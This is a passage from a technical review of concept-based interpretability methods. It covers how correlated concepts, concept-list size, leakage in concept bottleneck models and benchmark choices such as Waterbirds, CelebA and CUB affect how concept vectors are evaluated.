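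These calculations assume signals of equal strength, and their results depend mostly on the assumption about the true directions. If the network represents two concepts 60 degrees apart, then any perpendicular pair of vectors must have errors that add up to at least 30 degrees. The penalty would add error even to two vectors that were exactly right.

Overlap between concepts can also be informative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* accepts that some overlap may be inherent, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports that relations such as mutual exclusivity can help correct a model's concept predictions. For example, if a model scores a face as having both a goatee and no beard, one of the two scores is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether related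 concepts have the expected dependencies, which is a different aim from setting all their cosines to zero.

Vectors can also be distinct without being perpendicular. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examined vectors for 1,036 concepts in three language models. To estimate how much each direction varied by chance, it split the example stories for each concept into two halves and computed a vector from each. For every concept, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times this estimated noise. The directions therefore differ reliably, though a vector that always mixes the same two concepts would be just as stable.

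Another way to add a necktie without a mustache is to leave both vectors unchanged and subtract the step's component along "mustache", which keeps the mustache score constant. If the two vectors had a cosine of 0.5, the step would keep 87% of its length.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two attributes are correlated, a network can't store all the information about each in its own part of the representation and keep the two parts statistically independent. This doesn't rule out representing the attributes along perpendicular directions, because scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. On Waterbirds, images with a high score along the true background direction would usually have a high score along the true bird direction too, because the dataset pairs waterbirds with water backgrounds.

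Funke and colleagues show the difference with an example in which two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. The attributes have perpendicular directions, and noise is added to both. They predict the attributes under three conditions. The cosines in the last column are calculated from the weights they report.

| Requirement on the two scores | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 | Cosine between weight vectors |
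|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.34 |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% | −0.73 |
| Independent once either attribute is known | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0 |

Forcing the scores to be independent gives the worst predictions and weight vectors that are far from perpendicular. The conditional requirement recovers the true directions, which are perpendicular here. It would also recover them if they weren't perpendicular, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the angle between them in advance.

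Funke and colleagues applied the conditional requirement to networks trained on CelebA images in which "male" and "smiling" were correlated. A standard network failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the network with the conditional requirement. The requirement changes how the network is trained, so it can't correct vectors in a network that is already trained. Using groups of equal size or regressing on both labels has a similar aim for those vectors.

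Rane and colleagues object that a right-angle constraint addresses only one of the problems caused by analysing concepts one at a time. Their own method analyses all the concepts together, but it still needs a rule for assigning variance that two concepts share, and it credits that variance to the stronger contributor. If two attributes almost always occur together, the data can't determine which one should get the credit.

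### Changing the correlation step by step

Erogullari and colleagues tested the penalty on CelebA's natural correlations and on a correlation planted in FunnyBirds at a single strength, so their experiments don't show how strong a correlation the penalty can handle. To find out, researchers would have to test several strengths, as some earlier work on related methods did.

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied networks trained to recognise concepts directly, the first stage of a concept bottleneck model. For each pair of concepts in CUB, the bird dataset, they compared accuracy on test images with both concepts or neither to accuracy on images with only one. For strongly correlated pairs, such as a yellow belly and yellow underparts, accuracy was lower when only one was present. In a dataset of German traffic signs,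 only 18 of 903 concept pairs had enough images of each kind for this test.

They therefore generated pictures of 3D shapes, in which they could set the correlation between a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They tested the networks on pictures without the correlation. Accuracy on the torus stayed high. Accuracy on the icosphere held steady until the correlation reached about 0.9, then dropped. With less training data, it dropped at a lower correlation. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, the network was 99.5% accurate on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere.

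Planting a correlation between two shapes could also lower accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy fell to 44.0% on cubes and 77.2% on cylinders. Using a separate network for each concept largely prevented this, which suggests that the predictions for cubes and cylinders had relied on shared features.

Giving more weight to pictures with only one of the two correlated shapes also helped. For separate networks, it raised icosphere accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. Without the weighting, this small increase in correlation lowered accuracy by more than 21 percentage points, so an experiment at 0.88 alone would have made these networks look fairly robust.

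In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar sweep on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and made positive sentiment increasingly correlated with science. They kept the language models frozen and changed only the data used to train the interpretability methods.

The experiments compared linear probes with several sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Both were scored by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is calculated by finding the probe output or dictionary entry that correlates best with each concept's true labels, then averaging these correlations over all concepts.

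- Linear probes kept a steady MCC up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts, as did SpADE, a sparse autoencoder that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference in activations between two sentences, stayed steady up to 1.0.

Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of about 0.9, even though their MCC had already begun to fall and other methods' scores were steadier. Averaging also makes a drop in the scores for positive sentiment and science harder to see, because these two attributes make up only about 15% of the MCC. If both scores fell by 0.3 and nothing else changed, the MCC would fall by about 0.04.

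None of these thresholds applies directly to Waterbirds or CelebA. They come from experiments on language models with short generated sentences and four labelled concepts, and nobody has shown that image networks have the same limits. Even in Heidemann and colleagues' experiments with images, the threshold changed with the amount of training data.

Mueller and colleagues also changed individual dictionary entries and measured the effect on every concept. On average, the changes in the other concepts added up to more than the change in the intended one. Each sum covers seven to nine other values, so the effect on any single one could still be much smaller. These side effects were widespread at correlations of both 0.1 and 0.9, and they did not consistently increase with the correlation. Researchers who tested only at 0.9 could have wrongly attributed them to the correlation.

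Changing two entries together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the entries didn't interfere with each other, but each one still affected several concepts. Mueller and colleagues suggest that methods which aim for perpendicular directions may therefore fail to find independent mechanisms.

Rane and colleagues tested whether a VGG-16 skin-cancer classifier relied on a timestamp that it had never seen in training, so the timestamp's correct importance was zero. In the test images, they raised the timestamp's correlation with a microscope artefact, which the network did use, from 0.32 to 0.95. Scores from mean-difference vectors stayed at about 9% of the total at every correlation strength. Scores from classifier vectors jumped between 0.5% and 11% from one strength to the next, so a researcher who tested them at only one strength could have found almost no error or a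 serious one.

### What a sweep on Waterbirds would need

The removal results of Holstege and colleagues depend heavily on the chosen strength of the correlation. The gap between the best and worst entries grew from 0.3 points on the 50% version of Waterbirds to 30 points on the 90% version.

A sweep can also reverse the conclusion about a method. The next table shows results for the right-angle adjustment in the additive model, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and equal numbers of water and land backgrounds. The background signal is twice as strong as the bird signal. The entries are angles from the true direction, so smaller is better.

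| Correlation | Background vector, original | Background vector, adjusted | Bird vector, original | Bird vector, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.7° | 8.0° | 21.8° | 8.0° |
| 0.5 | 14.0° | 15.5° | 45.0° | 15.5° |
| 0.9 | 24.2° | 18.4° | 60.9° | 18.4° |

The adjustment always improves the bird vector, but it makes the background vector worse until the correlation reaches about 0.6. An experiment that tested only background vectors would therefore make the method look harmful at a correlation of 0.5 and useful at 0.9.

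The researcher also has to decide whether to vary the correlation in the network's training data, in the data used to learn the concept vectors, or in both. Holstege and colleagues varied both together, so a failure could come from either. Mueller and colleagues varied only the data for the interpretability methods. On Waterbirds, a researcher could measure errors in learning the vectors by training one network on uncorrelated images and learning its background vectors from increasingly skewed sets. The researcher could then measure changes in the network by training networks on increasingly skewed images and learning all their vectors from one balanced set.

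Every test set should have the same balanced groups, and every training set should be the same size. The number of minority images will still fall as the correlation rises. With 4,000 training images and equal numbers of each bird and background, there are 1,000 minority images at a correlation of 0.5 and 200 at 0.9. Repeating the 0.5 condition with a quarter or a fifth as many images would show how much of the decline comes from having fewer minority images to learn from.

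## How many concepts a comparison needs

A sweep over correlation strengths compares methods on a fixed list of concepts, and the usual Waterbirds list has only two, bird type and background. With a list that short, a method can easily succeed by luck. But with a long enough list, a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the class from concept scores alone, can be accurate even if the concepts are meaningless.

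### Success by luck on a short list

Suppose a researcher plants a shortcut in a network and tests whether a method can pick it from a list of $K$ candidates. Random guessing is right with probability $1/K$. With two candidates, guessing would get all of four independent tasks right 6.3% of the time, and all of five right 3.1% of the time. In that case, a method needs five correct answers out of five before the probability of doing as well by guessing falls below the usual 5% threshold.

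The figures in the next table are original calculations, not published results. The last two rows use a two-sided 5% significance level.

| | 2 concepts | 8 concepts | 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the shortcut by guessing | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/40 |
| Correct answers in a row needed to bring chance below 5% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cosines between pairs of concept vectors | 1 | 28 | 780 |
| Rank correlation that two importance rankings must exceed | Not possible | 0.74 | 0.31 |
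| Concepts on which one method must beat another | Not possible | 8 | 27 |

$K$ concepts have $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise cosines. Two concepts can be ranked in only two ways, so unrelated rankings agree half the time. In the last row, each concept is a coin toss between two equally good methods. With eight concepts, one method would have to win on all eight to meet the usual 5% significance threshold, because a split of seven to one or wider occurs by chance 7% of the time.

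These calculations assume independent concepts, and correlated concepts count for less than their number. One common way to estimate the effective number is

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between concepts $i$ and $j$, and each concept has a correlation of 1 with itself. By this measure, bird type and background in Waterbirds count as 1.1 concepts, and blond hair and gender in CelebA as 1.8. "Water" and "land" count as exactly one, since each is the reverse of the other.

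Correlation can also reduce the effective number of concepts in a longer list. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the eight CelebA attributes most evenly split between present and absent: smiling, male, heavy makeup, mouth open, attractive, wearing lipstick, high cheekbones and wavy hair. Three of these are related to smiling, and the other five are probably related to gender. If the correlation were 0.6 within each set and zero between the sets, the eight attributes would count as about 3.7 independent ones. A method that had found only "something to do with gender" would also have a one in five chance of naming the right attribute, rather than one in eight.

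A longer list of concepts produces more false positives when the researcher tests each concept separately. Testing 40 irrelevant concepts at the 5% level will flag two on average, and if the tests are independent, it will flag at least one 87% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring concept avoids this problem, but only if the researcher knows that there is exactly one shortcut.

### How meaningless concepts can give high accuracy

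Leakage is information about the label that concept scores contain beyond what the concepts mean. A score for "black wings" is a number rather than a yes or no, and small differences in it can help identify the species even if they have nothing to do with wing colour.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models on CUB in several ways. When the final layer learned from the true yes/no concept labels, the model misclassified 24.0% of birds. When they trained the concept scores and the final layer together, the error rate fell to 19.9%, close to the 17.5% of an ordinary network. They note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve the species prediction. Part of the gain may therefore be leakage.

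With many concepts, a model doesn't even need to adjust the scores. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, $b$ for the bird and $g$ for the background, and that two meaningless concepts happen to have these scores:

$$\text{granite}=0.6b+0.8g,\qquad \text{mirror}=0.8b-0.6g$$

Neither score isolates the bird, but $0.6\,\text{granite}+0.8\,\text{mirror}$ equals $b$ exactly. The final layer can learn these weights, and its explanation of a waterbird will then be in terms of granite and mirrors.

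Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version. They draw $K$ concept vectors at random in a $d$-dimensional activation space and ask how well a linear layer on those concepts can imitate a linear classifier with weights $w$ on the activations themselves. The average squared error satisfies

$$E(K)\le\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{K}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ for } K<d,\qquad E(K)=0\ \text{ for } K\ge d$$

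where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. Once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, they cover the whole space and lose nothing. With 112 concepts and the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's final layer, the bound is only 5% lower than with no concepts at all. But the bound is an upper limit, and far fewer random concepts may be enough if the activations vary mainly in a few directions.

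### Limiting the concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues propose to compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer:

$$\text{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{W_{ij}\neq 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. If "waterbird" uses hooked beak, webbed feet and lake, and "landbird" uses short beak and forest, the NEC is $(3+2)/2=2.5$. The procedure for reaching a target NEC starts with a strong penalty on non-zero weights, which leaves very few of them, and lowers the penalty step by step until the NEC is close to the target. It then deletes the smallest weights to match the target exactly.

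They recommend a value of 5, so that a person can easily inspect every concept behind a decision. Listing the five largest weights of an unrestricted model is not a substitute, because the remaining weights can also affect its predictions. When they deleted those remaining weights in three earlier kinds of bottleneck model on CUB, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed.

A small NEC should also make random concepts less useful. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random concept layer came close to full accuracy when the NEC was large, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the NEC fell. The next table gives the accuracy in per cent of random concepts, LF-CBM (an earlier method), and VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from the output of an object detector.

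| Dataset and network | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average over NEC 5–30 | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 77.5 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 | 47.2 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 39.6 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

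The last row is an exception. With five random concepts per species, the model still classified 68.9% of the birds correctly, 15 points more than LF-CBM did with named concepts. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already been trained to recognise the 200 species, so its activations separate them strongly in many directions. Networks for Waterbirds are usually fine-tuned on bird type, and a two-class task needs only one good direction, so a low NEC may do little to prevent random concepts from reaching high accuracy there.

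NEC also doesn't measure how many concepts the final layer could choose from. The random layer for CUB had 512 concepts, and training could select the few most useful ones. In a 512-dimensional space, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.035 with any given target, but the best of 512 random directions typically reaches about 0.14. A fair random baseline therefore needs the same number of candidate concepts and the same NEC as the method it is compared with.

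### Random words and labels tied to classes

In *Concept Flow Models* (June 2026), Wang and Paschke replaced the concepts of a CLIP-based bottleneck model with random phrases from a dictionary. With 64 phrases and 512-dimensional embeddings, the model reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for a classifier trained directly on the embeddings.

They also compared random phrases with an equal number of concepts that a language model had written for the task. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of an ordinary ("flat") bottleneck model and of their own model, which arranges the classes in a tree with its own concepts at each branching point.

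| Dataset | Concepts in total | Flat, random | Flat, written for the task | Tree, random | Tree, written for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the meaning of the concepts was worth less than two percentage points to the flat model. The tree gained much more from meaningful concepts, mainly because it did worse with random ones. Wang and Paschke measure this as the relative improvement over random concepts:

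$$\text{SIR}=\frac{\text{accuracy with meaningful concepts}-\text{accuracy with random concepts}}{\text{accuracy with random concepts}}$$

For the tree on CIFAR-10, this is 19.8%, compared with 1.9% for the flat model.

Neither the tree nor the measure carries over well to Waterbirds. A tree with two classes has a single branching point, so it is a flat model. The measure has a lower ceiling with two classes. The largest possible SIR is 100% if random concepts do no better than guessing on a balanced test set, and 11% if they reach 90% accuracy. With 200 equally common species, guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so the ceiling is 19,900%. A low SIR on Waterbirds would therefore mean something different from a low SIR on CUB.

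A model can leak even when each prediction uses only one or two concepts, as De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found for VLG-CBM in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. To save work, VLG-CBM checks for each concept only in images of the classes that are supposed to have it. A concept listed for one species can then be marked as present only in pictures of that species, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species. When random words replaced the concepts, VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network on CUB, using only one or two of those words per prediction. Its accuracy dropped substantially when De Santis and colleagues checked for every concept in every image.

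Some of VLG-CBM's lead in the earlier table may therefore come from the labels rather than from better concepts. The same labelling shortcut would be worse on Waterbirds, because if the detector looked for "webbed feet" only in pictures of waterbirds, a model could solve the whole task using that concept alone.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their CUB model and the ordinary network it came from on Waterbirds images. Both were 69.8% accurate, compared with 75.8% and 76.7%, respectively, on the original photographs. They report only overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show which groups became harder or whether any concept score changed with the background.

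### A limit that depends on the number of classes

De Santis and colleagues also object to comparing models at a fixed NEC. A model with $C$ classes can use at most $\text{NEC}\times C$ different concepts, so the same limit is much tighter for a task with few classes. In their example, an NEC of 5 allows 15 concepts for three classes. By the same arithmetic, it allows 10 for two classes and 1,000 for 200.

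With two classes, an NEC of 5 usually allows only five concepts in total, not 10, because both classes use the same ones. A concept that counts for "waterbird" usually counts equally against "landbird", and the penalty these models use favours splitting the weight evenly between the two outputs. De Santis and colleagues also get five for a two-class model with a single output. Five concepts are very few for a class that includes albatrosses, puffins and mallards.

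Their replacement, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts per decision. For one image and one class, the contribution of concept $k$ is the absolute value of its score times its weight, $u_k=|s_kW_k|$. Sorted from largest to smallest, the contributions are $u_{(1)},u_{(2)},\dots$, and the count for that decision is

$$\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}u_{(j)}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\Big\}$$

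The NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. With $\tau=0.95$, an NCC of 5 means that, on average, five concepts make up at least 95% of the total contribution. A model can have a large vocabulary of concepts and still use only a small part of it for each image.

Their concept sets suggest when this matters. For seven classes of skin images they had 73 concepts, more than twice the 35 that an NEC of 5 allows. For the 200 species of CUB they had 278, well under the limit of 1,000. They did not test a task with two classes.

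Suppose a waterbird classifier has 20 concepts, each describing one kind of bird. Every picture has exactly one of these concepts, each concept is present in 5% of the pictures, and all the weights are equally large. The NEC is 20, so an NEC limit of 5 would rule this model out. If absent concepts had a score of zero, the NCC would be 1, which matches the intuition that one concept explains each decision.

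De Santis and colleagues, however, standardise the scores to a mean of zero before the final layer. A present concept then scores 4.36 and an absent one −0.23. The 19 absent concepts together contribute as much as the present one, so reaching 95% of the total takes 19 of the 20 concepts. Whether NCC solves the two-class problem therefore depends on how the model scores absent concepts. NCC is almost as strict as NEC when concepts are rare and scores are standardised.

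NCC can also be too lenient. Because it adds up absolute values, the explanation can leave out concepts that decide a close case in a two-class task. Suppose the five largest contributions to the "waterbird" output are +2.0, −1.8, +1.5, −1.2 and −0.6, and ten minor concepts each contribute +0.03. The top five make up 96% of the total absolute contribution, so the NCC for this decision is 5. Their signed sum is −0.1, which favours "landbird", but the ten minor concepts raise it to +0.2, so the model predicts "waterbird".

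De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that NCC does not eliminate leakage. On CUB, their model did better with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference largely disappeared at 10 and above.

### A leakage test that works with two classes

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) use a more direct test in *Measuring What Matters*. They replace each concept score with the model's own yes/no answer, so 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0. The yes/no answers don't change, so a drop in accuracy means the model was using information in the exact scores.

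This test used synthetic images of robots that belong to one of two types. Each robot has nine body parts, each part takes one of two basic forms, and a known rule links the parts to the robot's type. The researchers can therefore choose which concepts are relevant, which have labels and how often the labels are wrong.

When an AI system had chosen or labelled the concepts, replacing the concept scores with the model's own answers lowered accuracy about as much as correcting them with the true labels did. In one case, correcting every concept lowered a standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. When the concepts were the ones in the rule and had correct labels, correcting them raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

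The test would be easy to run on Waterbirds, and it doesn't depend on the number of concepts or classes. But it detects only leakage through the exact scores, so it would miss a "webbed feet" concept whose yes/no answer already meant "waterbird".

### Concept sets for CelebA, CUB and Waterbirds

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. CUB appears in 72 of them and CelebA in 21, while Waterbirds is not among the ten most common datasets. Those ten datasets each have between 4 and 312 labelled concepts. Researchers rarely use all of a dataset's concepts, and they choose subsets for different reasons.

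| Data | Concepts | Classes | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 6 of the 8 attributes that define the class | 256 | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues |
| CelebA | 8 balanced attributes | None (image generation) | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| CelebA | All 40 attributes | None (image generation) | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| CUB | 112 attributes | 200 | Koh and colleagues |
| Waterbirds | About 10 to 30 phrases, from a general concept bank and CUB bird features | 2 | Enouen and Galhotra |

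The first row comes from *Concept Embedding Models*, in which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) designed a task that the labelled concepts could not fully explain. They treated each of the $2^8=256$ combinations of the eight most balanced CelebA attributes as a class, but gave the models labels for only six of the attributes. Knowing those six perfectly would still leave four possible classes. If the other two attributes were balanced and independent of the six, the best possible accuracy from the six alone would be 25%.

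The attributes are correlated, so the real accuracy ceiling is higher, but a researcher could compute it from the labels. Accuracy above that ceiling would show that the model uses information beyond the six yes/no concepts. Some models are designed to do this. For example, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues represent each concept by a vector of 16 numbers so that it can carry more information than a yes or no.

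Choosing balanced attributes gives every concept plenty of positive and negative examples, but it leaves out blond hair, which only 15% of the training images have. The set of eight can't replace the usual CelebA test because it includes "male" but not blond hair, the label that "male" is supposed to be a shortcut for.

The 112 CUB attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, come from Koh and colleagues, who took a majority vote within each species because the original labels were noisy. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The attributes can therefore form at most 200 different patterns, one per species, and are less independent than one would expect from their number.

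Adding these attributes to Waterbirds would be more informative than using either dataset alone. Sagawa and colleagues placed birds on backgrounds at random within each class, so an attribute can be correlated with the background only through bird type. On average, its correlation with the background is 0.87 times its correlation with bird type. An attribute with a correlation of 0.5 with bird type would have a correlation of about 0.43 with the background. The dataset would then contain many concepts with a wide range of known correlations, and a researcher could check whether the error in each vector grows as the additive model predicts.

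### No general threshold

None of these studies supports a general minimum or maximum number of concepts. An NEC of 5 comes closest to a rule, but Srivastava and colleagues chose it because a person can easily inspect five concepts.

Kulkarni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the number of concepts. They tested the same methods with 8 CelebA attributes and with all 40, changing one concept inside an image generator and measuring how often the new image showed the change.

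| Method | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts | CUB, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with optimised changes | 59.9% | 58.3% | 45.1% |
| Controller with optimised changes | 50.8% | 49.7% | 49.3% |
| Autoencoder | 47.1% | 45.5% | 19.9% |
| Earlier concept bottleneck generator | 25.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |

Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 40 barely changed the scores and did not change the ranking of the four methods. Switching to CUB swapped the first and second methods, and the third and fourth. In this comparison, adding a second dataset was more informative than adding 32 attributes from the first. The comparison covered image generators, so the result may not hold for concept vectors in classifiers.

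The robot experiment shows that a longer list of concepts can be worse. One bottleneck model had the seven concepts in the true rule, and another had 12 that annotators would probably list after seeing a limited sample. The longer list replaced "foot shape" with six specific kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had a kind that was not on it. With every concept corrected, the model with seven concepts was 92.0% accurate and the model with 12 was 85.7% accurate, while an ordinary network reached 88%. Skirzyński and colleagues say their benchmarks are meant to diagnose models rather than rank them. This comparison also changed both the number and the kind of concepts. The same generator could separate these two effects by adding irrelevant body parts one at a time.

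There is no general threshold, so the number of concepts has to be chosen to suit the question. The minimums in the next table come from the chance calculations above and assume that the concepts are not strongly correlated.

| Question | Concepts needed | What else the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does one vector capture its concept? | 2: the concept and its main correlate | Balanced groups, and labels for any other likely correlates |
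| Can a method name the shortcut? | More than 20 for a single task, fewer over several tasks | Candidates that are easy to confuse with the shortcut |
| Which of two methods is better? | At least 6 if one wins every time, about 40 if it wins two-thirds of the time | More than one dataset |
| Can a method separate many vectors? | At least 3, preferably dozens | Both weakly and strongly correlated pairs |
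| Does a bottleneck model's accuracy come from what its concepts mean? | Far fewer than the dimensions of the activations | Equally many random concepts, and a test with yes/no scores |

The usual two-concept Waterbirds test is therefore adequate for the first question, where adding more concepts would not make up for having few minority images. It can't answer the fourth, because a researcher with only two vectors can't see whether separating them has pushed either one towards a third concept.

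## Audits of the datasets: labels, sample sizes and models that no longer take the shortcut

A removal test on Waterbirds is uninformative if the network doesn't rely on the background, even with the right number of concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) had planned to include the Waterbirds shortcut in a set of tests for sparse autoencoders on image networks. They dropped it because their three networks did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird type and background. The networks were DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet; and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions.

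### A score that needs a shortcut

The test they dropped uses the spurious correlation removal score, or SCR:

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{corrected}}-\text{acc}_{\text{original}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

The original accuracy is the accuracy of a probe for bird type trained on the skewed training set, and the oracle accuracy is that of a probe trained on balanced data. To get the corrected accuracy, the researcher deletes the dictionary entries that contribute most to the shortcut and retrains the probe on the rest. A score of 0 means that the deletion didn't help, and a score of 1 means that it helped as much as training on balanced data would have.

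The denominator is the harm the shortcut does, so when that harm is close to zero, small errors in the accuracies produce very large changes in the score. In each row of this example, the true score is 0.75, but the measured corrected accuracy is one percentage point too high.

| Original | Corrected | Oracle | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
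| 88.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 89.8% | 89.95% | 90.0% | 0.75 | 5.75 |

The score can also change sign. If the original probe has an accuracy of 90.2% and the oracle 90.0%, a deletion that raises accuracy to 91.0% gets a score of −4. Even on all 5,794 Waterbirds test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.2 points could easily be noise.

Dhimoila and colleagues give no accuracies for this decision and don't explain why the shortcut is missing. It may be missing because these networks already represent birds very clearly. ImageNet, for example, has dozens of bird classes. In the additive model, lowering the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the background's weight in a least-squares bird classifier from 61% of the bird's weight to 16%, even though the correlation in the data stays the same.

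A network that ignores the shortcut can still represent the background, so researchers can still test a "water background" vector by comparing its scores across groups and on pairs of images that show the same bird on different backgrounds. Tests that rely on accuracy improving when the concept is removed, or on water having a high TCAV score, no longer work.

### Evidence that CLIP still uses the background

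Other studies have found background effects in CLIP, whose training resembles SigLIP's. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Averaged over the two bird types, a water background made CLIP answer "waterbird" 13.4 percentage points more often. The same effect was 20.0 points for the standard classifier of Holstege and colleagues on their 90% version.

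*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) also found large accuracy gaps between groups of the same class in two CLIP models, along with heatmaps that did not highlight the bird. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024) plotted CLIP's Waterbirds features in two dimensions and found that the backgrounds separated well and the bird types poorly. The plot is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because two dimensions can leave out a direction that separates the bird types well, and a trained probe might find it.

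These results are compatible with those of Dhimoila and colleagues, because a classifier's reliance on the background depends on both the network and how the classifier uses the network's features. When CLIP classifies images by text description, the word "waterbird" may well match pictures of lakes, whereas a probe trained on thousands of labelled birds can learn to ignore the lake. On ImageNet classes, however, *From What to How* (2025) found text-based classification with CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine), and with writing inside the image, neither of which Waterbirds tests.

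Researchers still use Waterbirds with CLIP. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weights of CLIP's last four layers into 4,096 directions, describes each with five concepts, and asks a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the description relates to background or location. It then switches off every direction rated 3 or higher. The group accuracies of the unmodified network show whether such an experiment has a shortcut to remove.

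### Would natural photographs be a better test?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that existing test sets mostly reflect the shortcuts of networks trained on ImageNet and may therefore miss those of CLIP. They built CounterAnimal, a set of natural photographs of animals in common surroundings and in plausible but unusual ones. The drop in accuracy between the two groups is meant to measure reliance on the background. They report that CLIP models with different architectures and training data learned these shortcuts, while the effect on ImageNet models was limited. Larger models and better training data reduced the effect.

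But photographs in unusual surroundings may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as a smaller or partly hidden animal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this by cutting out the animals and putting them on plain grey. The gaps stayed at around 10% and 6% for two CLIP models, so the backgrounds alone can't explain them.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a similar objection. A model can correctly identify a water ouzel from the water in the background, or mistake a jaguar for a cheetah even though it is attending to the animal. The paper therefore introduces COVAR, a dataset of controlled image variants, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on it.

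CounterAnimal has more realistic images, but a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret on Waterbirds, because its birds are assigned to backgrounds at random within each class.

### Do the benchmarks agree about methods?

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods to examine whether the same methods work best across such datasets. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in different contexts, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting, was the second worst on NICO++.

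They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions:

- Standard training should produce unequal accuracy across groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
- Different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks of similar difficulty.

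For the last condition they need a measure of how much difficulty comes from the shortcut. They train one network in the standard way and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compare how well each explains the labels of the worst test group:

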